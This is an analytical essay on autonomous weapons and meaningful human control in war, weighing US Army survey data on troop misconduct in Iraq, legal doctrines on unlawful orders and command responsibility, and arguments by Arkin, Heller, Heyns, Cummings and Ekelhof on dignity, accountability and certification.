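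In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an official who presented the results says that anger is normal in troops who have seen friends killed, and that those who had such thoughts did not act on them or mistreat anyone. The survey doesn't support her claim about mistreatment, since a tenth of the troops admitted to it. She may have been right about torture, since the published questions covered whether troops would allow it but not whether they had done it.

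### From attitudes to conduct

Soldiers' survey answers about whether torture is acceptable may not predict how they will behave. The following year's survey, the U.S. Army's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V Operation Iraqi Freedom 06-08* (2008), notes that psychologists have found the direct link between attitudes and behaviour to be "quite weak", so it concentrates on what soldiers said they had done.

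Those answers have problems too. Nobody had validated the ethics questions, so they had no established standard for a high or low score. The sample wasn't random. In 2007 each of eight brigades surveyed 25 soldiers from each of ten companies, and local leaders chose the companies and the individuals according to who was available. Most came from front-line companies, so the figures don't represent all 138,000 American soldiers then in Iraq. Some respondents probably kept quiet about what they had done. To encourage honesty, the researchers had used soft wording such as "when it was not necessary", which let soldiers decide for themselves what was necessary.

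The acts in the survey also differ greatly from an unlawful missile strike. Cursing at a villager is usually not a war crime, and a unit that "modifies" rules of engagement may still obey the law if the original rules were stricter than the law. None of the published questions covered knowingly firing at civilians. The survey is good evidence that a minority of troops mistreat people when they are free not to, which is enough to refute a claim that people in control always comply. It doesn't measure how often an operator will knowingly attack a civilian target.

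Soldiers who have seen more combat seem more likely to mistreat non-combatants or damage property. Warner and colleagues surveyed 421 soldiers from one brigade in 2008 and scored each soldier's exposure to combat from 0 to 45. After adjusting for age, rank, mental health and other factors, they found that each extra point multiplied the odds of having done either by about 1.07, so ten extra points would roughly double the odds. Post-traumatic stress disorder made no difference once they had taken combat into account. The 2007 Army survey had found that soldiers with mental health problems were about twice as likely to report unnecessary damage to property (19.1 against 9.9 per cent), but it adjusted for the hours they spent outside their bases, not for what happened to them there. Only 28 soldiers in the brigade admitted to hitting someone or damaging property, so Warner and colleagues' estimates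 are rough.

This could mean a drone operator at a distant base is less likely to commit crimes of rage than an infantryman, since nobody is ambushing her. But the combat exposures the researchers counted included seeing dead bodies, witnessing violence and knowing someone who had been killed, and an operator can experience all of these without leaving her base. *Engaged Leadership and Battlefield Ethics*, a US Army paper, lists low levels of training and poor unit discipline as further indicators of misconduct, and a remote unit can have both.

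### Ninety minutes of film clips

When the 2007 survey showed that conduct had barely changed, the general commanding American forces in central Iraq ordered a training programme. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, leaders showed their immediate subordinates short scenes from war films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*, then led a scripted discussion of what the soldiers in the scenes should have done. Those subordinates then taught their own subordinates, until the training had reached everyone.

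Warner and colleagues compared two random samples from a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. The 397 soldiers in the first sample answered in August 2007, before the training, and the 421 in the second answered three to four months after it.

| Answer | Before training | After training | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% | Yes |
| Damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% | Yes |
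| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% | No |
| Saw a unit member mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% | Yes |
| Unit members "modify" the rules of engagement | 6.6% | 4.5% | No |
| Unit members "ignore" the rules of engagement | 3.3% | 2.6% | No |
| Would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 41.6% | 64.4% | Yes |
| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% | Yes |

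These are large changes for an hour and a half of teaching, and they may not all be real. The study had no comparison group of untrained soldiers. The soldiers had also just heard from their own commanders which answers were right, so they may have been less willing to admit mistreatment, even anonymously. The fall in mistreatment they reported seeing is a little more convincing than the fall in what they admitted doing, because they had less reason to hide what others had done.

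Time could also explain part of the improvement, because the second survey came around eleven months into a 15-month deployment. Warner and colleagues reply that the brigade should have got worse without the training, since soldiers in Iraq generally behaved worse the longer they stayed. But the Army's 2007 survey found that unethical behaviour rose and then declined in the last four months of a deployment, and the brigade was close to that point. Soldiers' satisfaction with a course is also a poor guide to whether it works. In the same Army survey, more soldiers than in 2006 thought their ethics training was adequate, but their reported conduct was largely unchanged and they were no more willing to report a comrade.

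Two ICRC studies help to explain why the person giving the lesson might matter. *The Roots of Behaviour in War* (2004) drew on psychological research and accounts from people who had fought. It found that combatants generally accept humanitarian rules but break them under the influence of authority and their group, and then justify doing so. It concluded that treating the combatant as morally independent is a mistake, and recommended clear orders and effective punishment rather than appeals to values. *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018), which covered armed groups as well as state forces, partly reversed that advice. It found that the law has more influence when fighters also see its values as their own, and that informal norms among comrades can be as powerful as formal rules.

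The two studies disagree about teaching values, but both give reason to doubt that an operator decides alone. She may have full control of the missile while her commander and the colleagues beside her strongly influence how she uses it. A force that wants its attacks to be lawful has to pay attention to these people as well as to what is on her screen.

### What the law does about unwilling soldiers

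Because soldiers can't simply be presumed to obey international humanitarian law, Additional Protocol I requires states to teach it to their forces and to make legal advisers available to commanders. These measures have little effect unless someone still has a decision to make when the training or advice applies. When a person is deciding whether to strike a particular truck, a lawyer can ask what it is carrying. If a munition will select among trucks for five hours, she can advise on the limits of the mission but not on the individual strikes. If an operator gets forty targets an hour, she will probably not see most of them. The protocol also doesn't give her a veto, so a commander who is determined to fire can do so against her advice.

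The operator has a stronger position, at least in law. Under customary law, every combatant has a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, obedience is a defence to a war crime only if the accused was legally obliged to obey and did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful.

An order is manifestly unlawful if its illegality is obvious, which depends on what the person receiving it can see. An officer who has seen grain under a truck's canvas would have no excuse for obeying an order to attack it. An operator given the same order with only a map reference and a confidence score might have no reason to object. The information that meaningful control requires therefore also enables operators to refuse unlawful orders, which gives a commander who wants obedient operators a motive to tell them less.

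Soldiers sometimes refuse to take part in atrocities. In March 1968 American troops killed several hundred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Some soldiers would not fire, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of villagers and had them flown to safety. But most of the killing went ahead. Lieutenant William Calley claimed he had been following orders, but a court-martial rejected this defense and convicted him of murder. He was the only person convicted over the massacre, which suggests how easily war crimes can go unpunished.

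Courts rarely learn of a crime unless someone reports it. The protocol requires commanders to report breaches and, where appropriate, to start disciplinary or criminal proceedings, but they often depend on their soldiers to tell them. In the 2006 survey, only 44 per cent of soldiers said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. A log of what the operator saw and when she fired can reveal a crime that her comrades don't report, but only if someone outside the unit can read it.

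At a trial, evidence that an operator had control helps the prosecutor prove intent. If the record shows that the officer had the grain on her screen for thirty seconds and could have diverted the missile, she will find it hard to argue that she meant to hit shells. An operator who approved the strike on the truck after a two-second glance can say that he believed the machine. Someone who launched a munition an hour earlier can say that she never intended it to strike that truck. Both may well be telling the truth, which is why it is hard, and often rightly so, to convict a person who lacked control.

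This gives a dishonest officer a reason to prefer less control. He could send a munition with a loosely drawn target profile towards a town he wants to punish, then blame the software. Heller thinks critics greatly overstate such gaps in accountability, and sees no significant difference in criminal responsibility between soldiers and autonomous weapons. He is right about a commander who deliberately programs a weapon to attack a market, because the target profile shows the commander's intent. His view is less convincing in a case like the overnight software update, where nobody can prove that the officer or the engineer expected civilians to die.

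### Answering for subordinates

Command responsibility can make superiors liable for their forces' crimes even if they gave no unlawful order. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, a military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known that they were committing the crimes or about to do so, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, stop them or refer them for investigation. The crimes must also result from his failure to control those forces properly.

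The doctrine helps prevent revenge, because it gives a commander a personal reason to notice that the officer's friend has just died and to take her off duty. It can be hard to apply to a commander far from the fighting. In 2018 the court's Appeals Chamber acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose troops had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. The majority thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties he faced as a remote commander with troops in a foreign country.

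Autonomous weapons also complicate command responsibility, the doctrine that makes a superior answer for other people's crimes. A munition isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime. If the operator who launched it didn't intend to hit civilians, she may not have committed one either, and then her commander has nothing to answer for under this doctrine. A prosecutor could still charge him over his own decision to use the weapon. Shany and Shereshevsky cite a proposal by the legal scholars Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias for a form of command responsibility that would cover what autonomous weapons do. Until states accept something like it, an operator's control over the weapon also affects whether her commander can be held liable.

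A commander whose rules of engagement authorise strikes on every truck from the depot has done more than fail to supervise, and a prosecutor could try to show that he ordered the unlawful attacks. Under Additional Protocol I, the state is also responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation, though in practice someone has to be willing to enforce this.

### Machines without hatred

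The roboticist Ronald Arkin believes that machines could prevent many of these crimes. In Trabucco and Heller's summary of his argument, soldiers have a "dismal record" of compliance, partly because of emotions such as hatred, which machines don't feel. A machine could also watch the soldiers it works with and report their crimes objectively. Arkin thinks using such weapons could be a moral requirement if they reduced harm to civilians.

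The evidence from Iraq gives his first point some support. If mistreatment rises with exposure to combat, using weapons that can't grieve for friends killed in an ambush would remove one motive for revenge. His point about reporting is relevant because a large share of soldiers would stay silent about a killing. But a force can improve reporting without giving up human control, since a recorder works just as well on a drone that a person is flying.

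Arkin's argument is weaker when orders are unlawful. Heller points out that an autonomous weapon doesn't decide anything in the way a soldier does, because it carries out targeting rules that people have given it. He uses this to answer those who say that only humans may decide to kill, but it also means that a weapon will carry out the wishes of a commander who acts from hatred, even though it feels none. If the commander enters the market as a target, a weapon built to follow his instructions will strike it, without the hesitation or disgust that might have stopped a soldier.

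Engineers could program a weapon to reject unlawful targets. This might stop a lone officer who can't alter the software, but it offers little protection against anyone who can. That includes a government that intends to attack civilians, since it decides whom its own software classifies as civilian.

The value of human refusal depends partly on how many people a crime requires. Suppose an attack on the market needs five people, each with a 10 per cent chance of refusing (the figures are invented). If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. If the commander needs only one technician to load a target profile, the chance is 10 per cent. People in the same unit don't decide independently, and the pressure to conform that the ICRC describes could bring the 41 per cent much closer to 10. A single refusal may not stop the attack, though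 the person who refuses becomes a witness.

Soldiers may be more willing to intervene than their answers about reporting suggest. In Warner and colleagues' first sample, 34 soldiers had seen a member of their unit mistreat a non-combatant, and 20 said they had stopped someone from doing so. The 20 may not all have been among the 34, and stopping a friend from mistreating a prisoner is easier than defying a superior officer. Still, these figures suggest that interventions weren't rare.

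In reply to the related argument about compassion, Heller says that compassion is irrelevant to obeying the law, and that anger and stress do far more harm in combat than compassion does good. But a soldier without compassion might still refuse an unlawful order because he fears prison or thinks massacres are beneath his profession. Nobody has measured whether replacing soldiers with machines would prevent more crimes committed in anger than it would enable crimes committed on orders, and the balance probably differs from one army to another. An army with lawful leaders and exhausted troops has the most to gain from Arkin's machines, but if the leaders are murderous, it is more important to keep soldiers who can refuse orders.

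A force could also require approval from both the operator and the software before a weapon fires. The software could block strikes on registered hospitals, and the operator could reject a target that the software allows. This would prevent some lawful attacks, and it would need an override procedure that a determined commander couldn't abuse without being noticed. But it would offer some protection against both an enraged operator and an unlawful instruction.

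### When the state is unwilling

During an attack, human control by itself does almost nothing to stop an operator who wants to break the law, and it may even give her more choice of victims. It is useful because it lets other people intervene or hold her accountable. Her commander can remove her, a colleague who sees the same screen can object, and a court can work out what she knew. These safeguards depend on the people around her wanting the law obeyed.

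If the state doesn't want to obey the law, the mechanisms for enforcing it largely stop working, because the same government writes the rules of engagement, appoints the legal advisers and decides whom to prosecute. The International Criminal Court can sometimes step in, but the United States, Russia, China and Israel are not members. A requirement of human control would make such a state depend on operators who might refuse orders or leak what they saw. The state could respond by choosing loyal crews and showing them very little, or by ignoring the requirement. A government willing to violate the much older and clearer ban on attacking civilians has no obvious reason to respect a new rule about how its weapons work.

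## Reasons for human control that do not depend on better compliance

Suppose the compliance assumption is false, and operators with full control over their weapons break the law more often than machines would. Many of the usual arguments for meaningful human control would then fail, because they depend on human control reducing unlawful attacks. Four other arguments might survive, which concern a person's freedom not to kill, the source of the law's authority, the dignity of the people under attack, and the need for someone to answer for a wrongful death.

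A hypothetical choice helps to show how strong these arguments are. A force has to carry out a series of attacks. An autonomous weapon would unlawfully kill ten people, while operators who control each attack under their commanders' supervision would unlawfully kill fifteen. No real commander could know these figures in advance, but assuming them rules out the reply that people would comply better with the law. Anyone who still prefers the operators has to explain what about human control justifies five more unlawful deaths.

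### The freedom not to kill

Shany and Shereshevsky oppose even autonomous weapons that follow the rules better than people do, for reasons that come down to four premises:

1. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them.
2. A person who controls an attack can therefore spare someone she may lawfully kill.
3. Once an autonomous weapon is operating without human control, nobody can make that choice.
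4. The possibility of that choice is valuable to people on both sides, even if nobody uses it.

One example comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier jump out of a trench and run along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but didn't, partly because a man holding up his trousers looked to him like a fellow creature, not a "Fascist".

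The philosopher Michael Walzer collected several stories of soldiers who held their fire. For Shany and Shereshevsky, these stories are about choice more than kindness. Their argument applies whether a soldier holds his fire out of pity, on principle or on a whim, so they don't have to show that soldiers' compassion outweighs their anger and cruelty. They care that the soldier can step outside his role and that the man he is aiming at can believe he may live. They connect this to dignity through the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that an autonomous person is partly the author of his own life.

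The freedom not to attack can also protect civilians. Suppose the supply truck really is carrying shells, the battery is about to fire on a river crossing, and the driver has his young daughter beside him. The officer might conclude that the strike is proportionate and still refuse. A munition that tested only whether the strike was lawful would attack.

Shany and Shereshevsky also worry that autonomous weapons could replace armies' selective use of force with "the full extent of permissible force, all the time". This part of the argument is weaker, because a commander can set much narrower limits than the law does, such as restricting a weapon to tanks. But she can't write an exception for a man holding up his trousers, because she wouldn't think of that case beforehand.

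Heller argues that compassion is too rare in combat to matter much. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet can't see anyone to pity, and a drone operator sees little more than smudges moving on a screen. He cites figures from Vietnam to show that nearly 90 per cent of soldiers will kill when they are legally entitled to.

Heller adds that compassion can have bad consequences. At Anzio, in Italy, during the Second World War, British soldiers noticed a German enjoying the spring weather, unaware that they could shoot him. They decided to scare him away. Their sergeant said they should have killed him, because he would now tell his friends exactly where their trenches were. Heller points out that a soldier who shows mercy can't know what the man he spares will do next. If enough soldiers refused to shoot, their side would lose, which would be bad if it was resisting aggression.

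The Vietnam figure measures whether soldiers fired at the enemy in combat. Those who didn't may have been frightened or had no clear shot, so the figure doesn't establish how often soldiers show mercy. Shany and Shereshevsky can also reply that a choice may be valuable even if people seldom use it, just as someone can value the right to refuse medical treatment without ever expecting to use it. This is a good reply for an infantryman, or for a drone operator with a clear picture, but it is much weaker for an artillery crew firing at a map reference, because they don't know whom they might spare.

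The Anzio case is harder to answer, because the soldiers' mercy may have put their own comrades at risk. People may also use their discretion unfairly. Orwell spared a man who seemed "similar to yourself", and an operator might be quicker to spare people who look or dress like her.

Shany and Shereshevsky concede that if autonomous weapons dramatically reduced harm, that benefit could override their argument. They also concede that weapons designed to show restraint would weaken the argument, though they see few signs that states plan to build any. Even with such weapons, someone would have programmed the acts of mercy in advance.

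### Rules that people are free to break

The 2013 argument about choosing compliance doesn't depend on people obeying the law better than machines either. Article 36 argued that the law gets its force from people who could break it but repeatedly choose to comply. It also assumed, without fully stating it, that a machine following its program makes no such choice. The organisation concluded that leaving judgements about distinction and proportionality to machines would bring "a fundamental change in the nature of the law".

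The argument is most plausible for proportionality. According to Article 36, this area of law develops as people argue over how much harm is excessive. If engineers wrote a fixed threshold into software, a force could apply it in thousands of attacks without anyone asking whether it was right.

But people would still be making choices. A government that programs its weapons to spare civilians has chosen to comply, and customary law depends more on what states do than on the decisions of individual soldiers. Rules also don't generally lose their authority when engineers make them harder to break. For example, a speed limiter stops a lorry driver from speeding without weakening the speed limit.

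Article 36 could reply that, unlike a speed limit, proportionality isn't a number, so engineers can't build it into a machine until someone has decided what it requires. This is a good reason for people to keep examining the software's decisions and arguing about its thresholds, but they could do that between missions. It is not clear why they would also need an operator who is free to commit a crime during the attack.

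### Dignity and deciding afresh

Christof Heyns, in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, asks two questions about machines that kill people. The first is whether they can target properly, and the second is whether they should have the power of life and death even if they can. Heyns, a former UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, thought they should not. His argument covers enemy soldiers whom the law allows an army to kill, as well as civilians:

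1. Every human life has a unique value, so each decision to take one crosses a new threshold.
2. To respect that value, a person must consider whether killing is necessary in the case at hand.
3. The people who program or launch a fully autonomous weapon decide in advance about hypothetical cases, and the weapon itself has no understanding of what a life is worth.
4. Killing people with such a weapon therefore violates their dignity, however accurate it is.

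Heyns compares these weapons to laws that make the death penalty mandatory for a certain crime, which are widely thought to violate the right to life because they prevent a judge from considering whether another punishment would do. He also cites a 2006 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court, which rejected a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down, partly to protect the passengers' dignity. He also argues that a person facing a human attacker can at least hope for mercy, even if the hope is usually futile.

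Heller argues that the weapon only carries out a decision that people have made. He adds that people have long used weapons in this way with little ethical objection. Since the 1960s, helicopter crews have been able to fire a torpedo that seeks out any submarine within its range, and troops have long fired into areas without knowing exactly who was there.

Heller also doubts that killing by people from a distance respects dignity any better than killing by machines. A bomber crew never sees the people it kills. In "signature strikes", American drones have attacked groups of unidentified men because they fitted a pattern associated with terrorism. The victim of a missile usually can't tell whether a person or a machine chose to fire it. Some victims might prefer a machine. He quotes the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, who suggests that a person dying at human hands may feel further anguish from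 knowing that the killer could take pity and won't.

A defender of the dignity argument could reply that these older practices may also be wrong, since people can accept a disrespectful practice for decades. But the argument would then condemn much of modern warfare, with autonomous weapons as only one example.

Heyns's position became more moderate than his best-known statement of it. In a passage that Heller quotes, Heyns wrote that for each use of force, "a human being should decide afresh" whether to cross that threshold. In his article on the dignified life, he requires deliberation at some point in the process leading to an attack, but not necessarily before every release of force. He thinks people might have meaningful control over a weapon that enters a building and kills only a commander whom a person has identified, particularly if it strikes soon after launch.

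On this version of the dignity argument, an air raid can respect dignity if somebody has considered whether that particular raid is necessary, while an autonomous weapon's five-hour search for anyone carrying a rifle probably can't. The distinction is real, but it doesn't neatly separate people from machines, because a signature strike that an officer approves after a brief glance would also fail.

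Heyns's ideas have had some influence on human rights law. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, whose members then included Heyns and Shany, published a comment on the right to life. According to Shany and Shereshevsky, the committee wrote that autonomous weapons without human compassion and judgement raise difficult questions, and that states should not develop or operate them until they have established that their use respects the right to life. It did not declare them unlawful. Shany and Shereshevsky think human rights law offers a firmer basis for requiring human control than humanitarian law does, but they are unsure that states will accept this.

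### Someone to answer for a death

Human Rights Watch argues that fully autonomous weapons would create an accountability gap, in which nobody could answer for a wrongful death. The argument has four premises:

1. Someone should answer for every wrongful death.
2. A machine can't answer for anything, because punishment can't make it suffer or deter it.
3. A person can fairly answer only for what she controlled.
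4. Nobody has meaningful control over what a fully autonomous weapon attacks.

Human Rights Watch adds that a legal requirement of human control would itself help, because a court could then convict a commander for using a weapon without such control, even if the weapon never made an unlawful attack.

Heller accepts that there would be gaps in responsibility, but says critics must show that they would be larger than existing ones. Criminal courts generally can't punish soldiers' honest mistakes either, even grossly negligent ones. He also thinks that having many people behind a weapon can make it easier to find someone responsible. Suppose a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who launched it may not have known about the flaw, but a court might still convict a programmer who did.

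This is a strong reply to the claim about criminal law, but people can answer for a death in other ways. Heyns argues that even a lawful killing should rest on somebody's conscience, and that societies learn to avoid war partly from people who have had to live with having killed. A soldier who made an honest mistake can tell an inquiry what she saw and why she fired. If a machine made the mistake, perhaps nobody decided that the victim should die, though an engineer can explain why the software failed and the state can pay compensation.

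Heller's criticism therefore removes only some of the gap, though what remains is more a gap in moral responsibility than in criminal liability. Human control also makes it possible to hold someone responsible but doesn't ensure that it happens. For example, a court convicted only one man for the My Lai massacre, although soldiers controlled every shot.

### Ten deaths or fifteen

In the hypothetical choice, accountability favours the operators only if somebody holds them to account. If nobody answers for the machine's ten deaths, somebody must answer for at least six of the operators' fifteen for the operators to leave fewer deaths unanswered. If four of the fifteen were deliberate and courts convicted everyone responsible for those, but nobody answered for the mistakes, eleven deaths would remain unanswered, one more than with the machine. Any argument that convictions deter future crimes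 is about compliance, and the figure of fifteen already includes any deterrent effect on these operators.

The argument from choosing compliance is weaker. The operators presumably obeyed the law in many other attacks, and on Article 36's view those choices help to sustain it. If the law would weaken without those choices and more people would die later, the argument again depends on compliance. If not, five people die so that the law can remain a matter of human choice during attacks. That does not seem to justify their deaths, especially when people could still debate and revise the rules without human choice during attacks.

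We also have to count lawful deaths to test the argument from discretion. Suppose the law permits the force to kill 200 enemy soldiers in these attacks, and the machine kills all 200.

| Who attacks (invented figures) | Lawful targets spared | Lawful deaths | Unlawful deaths | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0 | 200 | 10 | 210 |
| Operators who spare nobody | 0 | 200 | 15 | 215 |
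| Operators who spare 2.5% | 5 | 195 | 15 | 210 |
| Operators who spare 10% | 20 | 180 | 15 | 195 |

If the operators spare more than one soldier in forty, fewer people die in these attacks under human control, even though more die unlawfully. But the people they spare are soldiers who may fight again, while the law protected all fifteen of the people they kill unlawfully. If those fifteen are civilians, the force spares enemy soldiers but kills more bystanders than it would without human control.

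Shany and Shereshevsky value the choice itself as well as the lives it saves, so they might prefer the operators even if unlawful deaths were higher. That depends on whether cutting unlawful deaths by a third counts as a dramatic improvement, and they set no threshold. Heller quotes other critics of autonomous weapons, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who write that a much larger reduction, from 10,000 civilian casualties to 1,000, might well outweigh their moral objection.

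Dignity is the strongest of these reasons for keeping operators in control. Heyns argues that the right to life protects a dignified life, not mere survival, so he doesn't think better targeting can make up for the loss of dignity. The German ruling gives him only limited support, because shooting down the airliner would have required the state to deliberately kill innocent passengers to save other people. A force that chooses the more accurate weapon isn't doing that.

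The additional victims have dignity too. If villagers near the road had to choose, most would presumably want the lower risk of being killed, even if nobody would think about them individually before a strike. Respect for them hardly seems to require the higher risk. The dignity argument for human control is stronger for enemy soldiers, who are the intended targets with either the machine or the operators, but human control would still put the villagers at higher risk.

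These arguments also assume that operators use their control. Shany and Shereshevsky see an important moral difference between autonomous weapons and systems that only recommend targets, because with the latter a person still chooses whether to attack. But if an operator approves every recommendation by reflex, she isn't exercising discretion or deciding afresh. The force would then accept five more deaths for almost no benefit.

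The force might not have to choose between ten unlawful deaths and fifteen. Suppose the machine selects the targets and an operator can only cancel its strikes. She could spare the man holding up his trousers, but a colonel who wanted to attack a market could not use a veto to do it. As long as waiting for her decision didn't make the strikes less accurate, there would be no more than ten unlawful deaths, and fewer if she caught some of the machine's mistakes.

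A human veto could satisfy both of the arguments that still favour the operators. Shany and Shereshevsky's definition of control requires only that a person can intervene during the attack, and Heyns accepts that a power to override the machine might be enough if people have time to use it. The weapon would be slower, because it would have to wait while somebody checked the target, and some lawful targets would escape. Against an incoming missile, or with a fast swarm, nobody would have time to use the veto, and the force would again have to choose between the machine and the operators.

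## Human control exercised before the attack

Nobody has time to veto the strikes of a fast swarm, but people still decide beforehand which weapons to buy, where to send them and which targets to list. Several proposals concentrate human effort on these earlier decisions, relying less on an operator's good judgment under pressure and more on engineers, planners and commanders.

### Certification instead of control

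Mary Cummings, a robotics professor who once flew F/A-18 fighters for the US Navy, made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019). She considers meaningful human control an illusion because it gives people tasks they are likely to fail at. She would replace it with meaningful human certification, in which people approve the target and test the weapon before launch.

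Certification has two layers. In the first, a senior decision-maker applies the rules on distinction and proportionality to certify that a target is legitimate under specified conditions. In the second, the manufacturer and the armed service that buys the weapon must prove that it can identify and engage such a target better than a person could in similar circumstances. The weapon must also respond to unexpected events and comply with the rules of engagement. Cummings would make industry share the burden of proof and would end the American practice of indemnifying weapons manufacturers against battlefield accidents.

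How much a weapon must be shown to do depends on its target. A static target, such as a bridge or a warehouse, does not move, and planners may study it for weeks. Cummings thought machines already did better than pilots against such targets. A Tomahawk cruise missile can fly more than 1,000 miles and hit within metres of its aim point by matching the ground below against stored images, without machine learning. A dynamic target moves or appears without warning, so somebody has to identify it very quickly. Cummings thought machines were not ready for this. She showed how a deep-learning program that recognised a school bus or a fire engine in a normal position could fail when the vehicle was in an unusual one, such as on its side, which is common on a battlefield.

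She illustrates the distinction with two disasters. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft dropped a satellite-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 others. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process had not caught the mistake.

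The other case involved a dynamic target. On 14 April 1994, American F-15 fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq when they met two US Army Black Hawk helicopters. The pilots mistook them for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the colleague on the same aircraft who was talking to the fighters didn't know. One government investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

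The helicopter case supports Cummings's claim that people make poor decisions under pressure. But it doesn't support certification yet, because she thought machines would have done worse and wanted people to keep control over dynamic targets until that changed.

The embassy case is awkward for her proposal. The people who chose the target were not under fire and had time for a review, and the weapon seems to have gone where they sent it. The error was in certifying the target, so a certificate for the bomb would still have been accurate. Cummings replies that it is clear who is accountable for such a mistake. That helps investigators, but it would not have saved the journalists. More control in the cockpit would probably not have saved them either, because the crew had no reason to doubt the coordinates.

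Certification therefore assumes that officials will judge correctly before the attack, rather than that an operator will judge correctly during it. It also assumes that these officials will act on what they know, which is the other half of the compliance assumption. For example, a general who wants to destroy a market can certify it as a target, and a well-tested missile will hit it.

### How much testing is enough

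Proving that a weapon does better than a person takes many tests. Suppose that trained operators wrongly select one in every thousand civilian vehicles they assess (an invented figure). If a weapon had the same error rate, the chance that it would make no mistakes on *n* civilian vehicles would be 0.999ⁿ. To bring that chance below 5 per cent, testers need about 3,000 vehicles, and they need more if the weapon makes even one mistake.

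Those 3,000 trials establish the error rate only for conditions like those tested. Results from open desert show little about how a weapon will perform in a town in the rain, or against an enemy who paints his trucks to look like ambulances. The testers also need the human error rate for comparison, and hardly anyone has that figure.

Cummings admits that, when she wrote, engineers did not know how to predict when image-recognition software would make a mistake, and that driverless cars and surgical robots raised the same difficulty. She wanted international standards for certification, but described them as "as-yet-determined". For dynamic targets, certification was a future requirement that states had no procedure for applying.

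Heller nevertheless endorses her conclusion, but he describes the target layer more broadly, so that people could approve a general class of target as well as a particular one. This makes the proposal much more permissive. An official can look at a particular warehouse before certifying it, but certifying "enemy radars" means approving objects that nobody has found yet, in places nobody has checked.

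### Control spread over the targeting process

The lawyer Merel Ekelhof also looks beyond the moment of attack, but she keeps the idea of control. In *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control*, published by the ICRC in 2018, she wrote that "meaningful human control", "appropriate levels of human judgment" and similar formulas have a lot in common and the disputes about them are mostly marginal. She thought it more useful to ask where armed forces already exercise control.

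To answer this, Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, drew on NATO doctrine, on military courses and exercises she attended, and on conversations with more than fifty practitioners. NATO plans its attacks in a cycle of six phases:

1. The commander turns political aims into military objectives and sets limits, including on collateral damage.
2. Staff analyse possible targets, check them and rank them.
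3. Staff match each target with a weapon or a non-lethal method, and estimate the collateral damage.
4. The commander approves the list and assigns the targets to units.
5. The units plan their attacks in detail and carry them out.
6. Staff assess the results, which may change the objectives for the next round.

Debates about autonomous weapons concentrate on phase 5 because that is when a weapon searches and fires. In a planned attack, people have usually selected the target by then. During phase 2, they vet it by checking that the intelligence is correct and that the target does what they think it does. They also validate it by asking whether it is lawful, whether attacking it serves the commander's objectives, what the risks to civilians are, and what would happen if they left it alone. Lawyers and other advisers discuss the target with the commander before it goes on the final list.

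Ekelhof stresses that this work is never finished. An armed group may use a hospital as a command centre and leave a week later, and local people may then start using the building again. A target file that was accurate when it was written would soon be out of date, and an attack based on it could harm civilians.

Her account shows that a rule about the operator alone would miss much of the targeting process. Practitioners told her that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. Software that selects which images those staff see, or labels a group of men as hostile, may affect an attack more than the software in the missile does, even if a person approves every strike.

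Ekelhof replaces the assumption that one operator will judge correctly with the assumption that a large organisation will. That is reasonable when different people catch different mistakes, but each may also assume that someone else has checked. Over northern Iraq, one person on the radar aircraft knew about the helicopters, but nobody told the fighter pilots. Ekelhof accepts that such complex processes are prone to human error and spread out responsibility, and that new technology could leave nobody accountable if armed forces introduce it carelessly.

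The full process also covers only part of a war. Ekelhof excludes self-defence, because soldiers have no time for the process, and says that forces compress the steps for targets that appear late. She reports that NATO members ran out of prepared targets within days or weeks in the Balkans, in Libya in 2011, and at the start of the campaign against ISIS. An account of control that relies on months of analysis is least reassuring for strikes made after that point.

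### Moving decisions out of the heat of the moment

In his study for CNA, Lewis argued for earlier human involvement because he had found that American troops often misidentified civilians. He wanted states to stop concentrating on the person at the trigger and consider every available way to prevent mistaken attacks.

One of Lewis's examples is the American F/A-18 that a Patriot battery shot down on 2 April 2003. An early-warning aircraft had identified the jet as friendly, but the Patriot system classified it as a ballistic missile. An operator ordered the launchers into a mode in which they could fire, and the system attacked a few seconds later. A better decision in those seconds might have saved the pilot, but Lewis lists other opportunities that people had missed. Planners could have set up corridors for aircraft returning to base. The crew of the early-warning aircraft could have worked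 with the battery to build a shared picture of the sky. The battery could have consulted a higher headquarters that might have known more.

In Afghanistan, commanders began making changes of this kind in 2009. Before an operation, they used surveillance to learn what normal civilian life looked like in the area, so that troops were less likely to find ordinary activity suspicious. They also put snipers in key positions beforehand, which reduced the need for artillery and bombs if fighting started. Commanders made so many changes at once that we can't tell how much each one contributed to the fall in civilian casualties.

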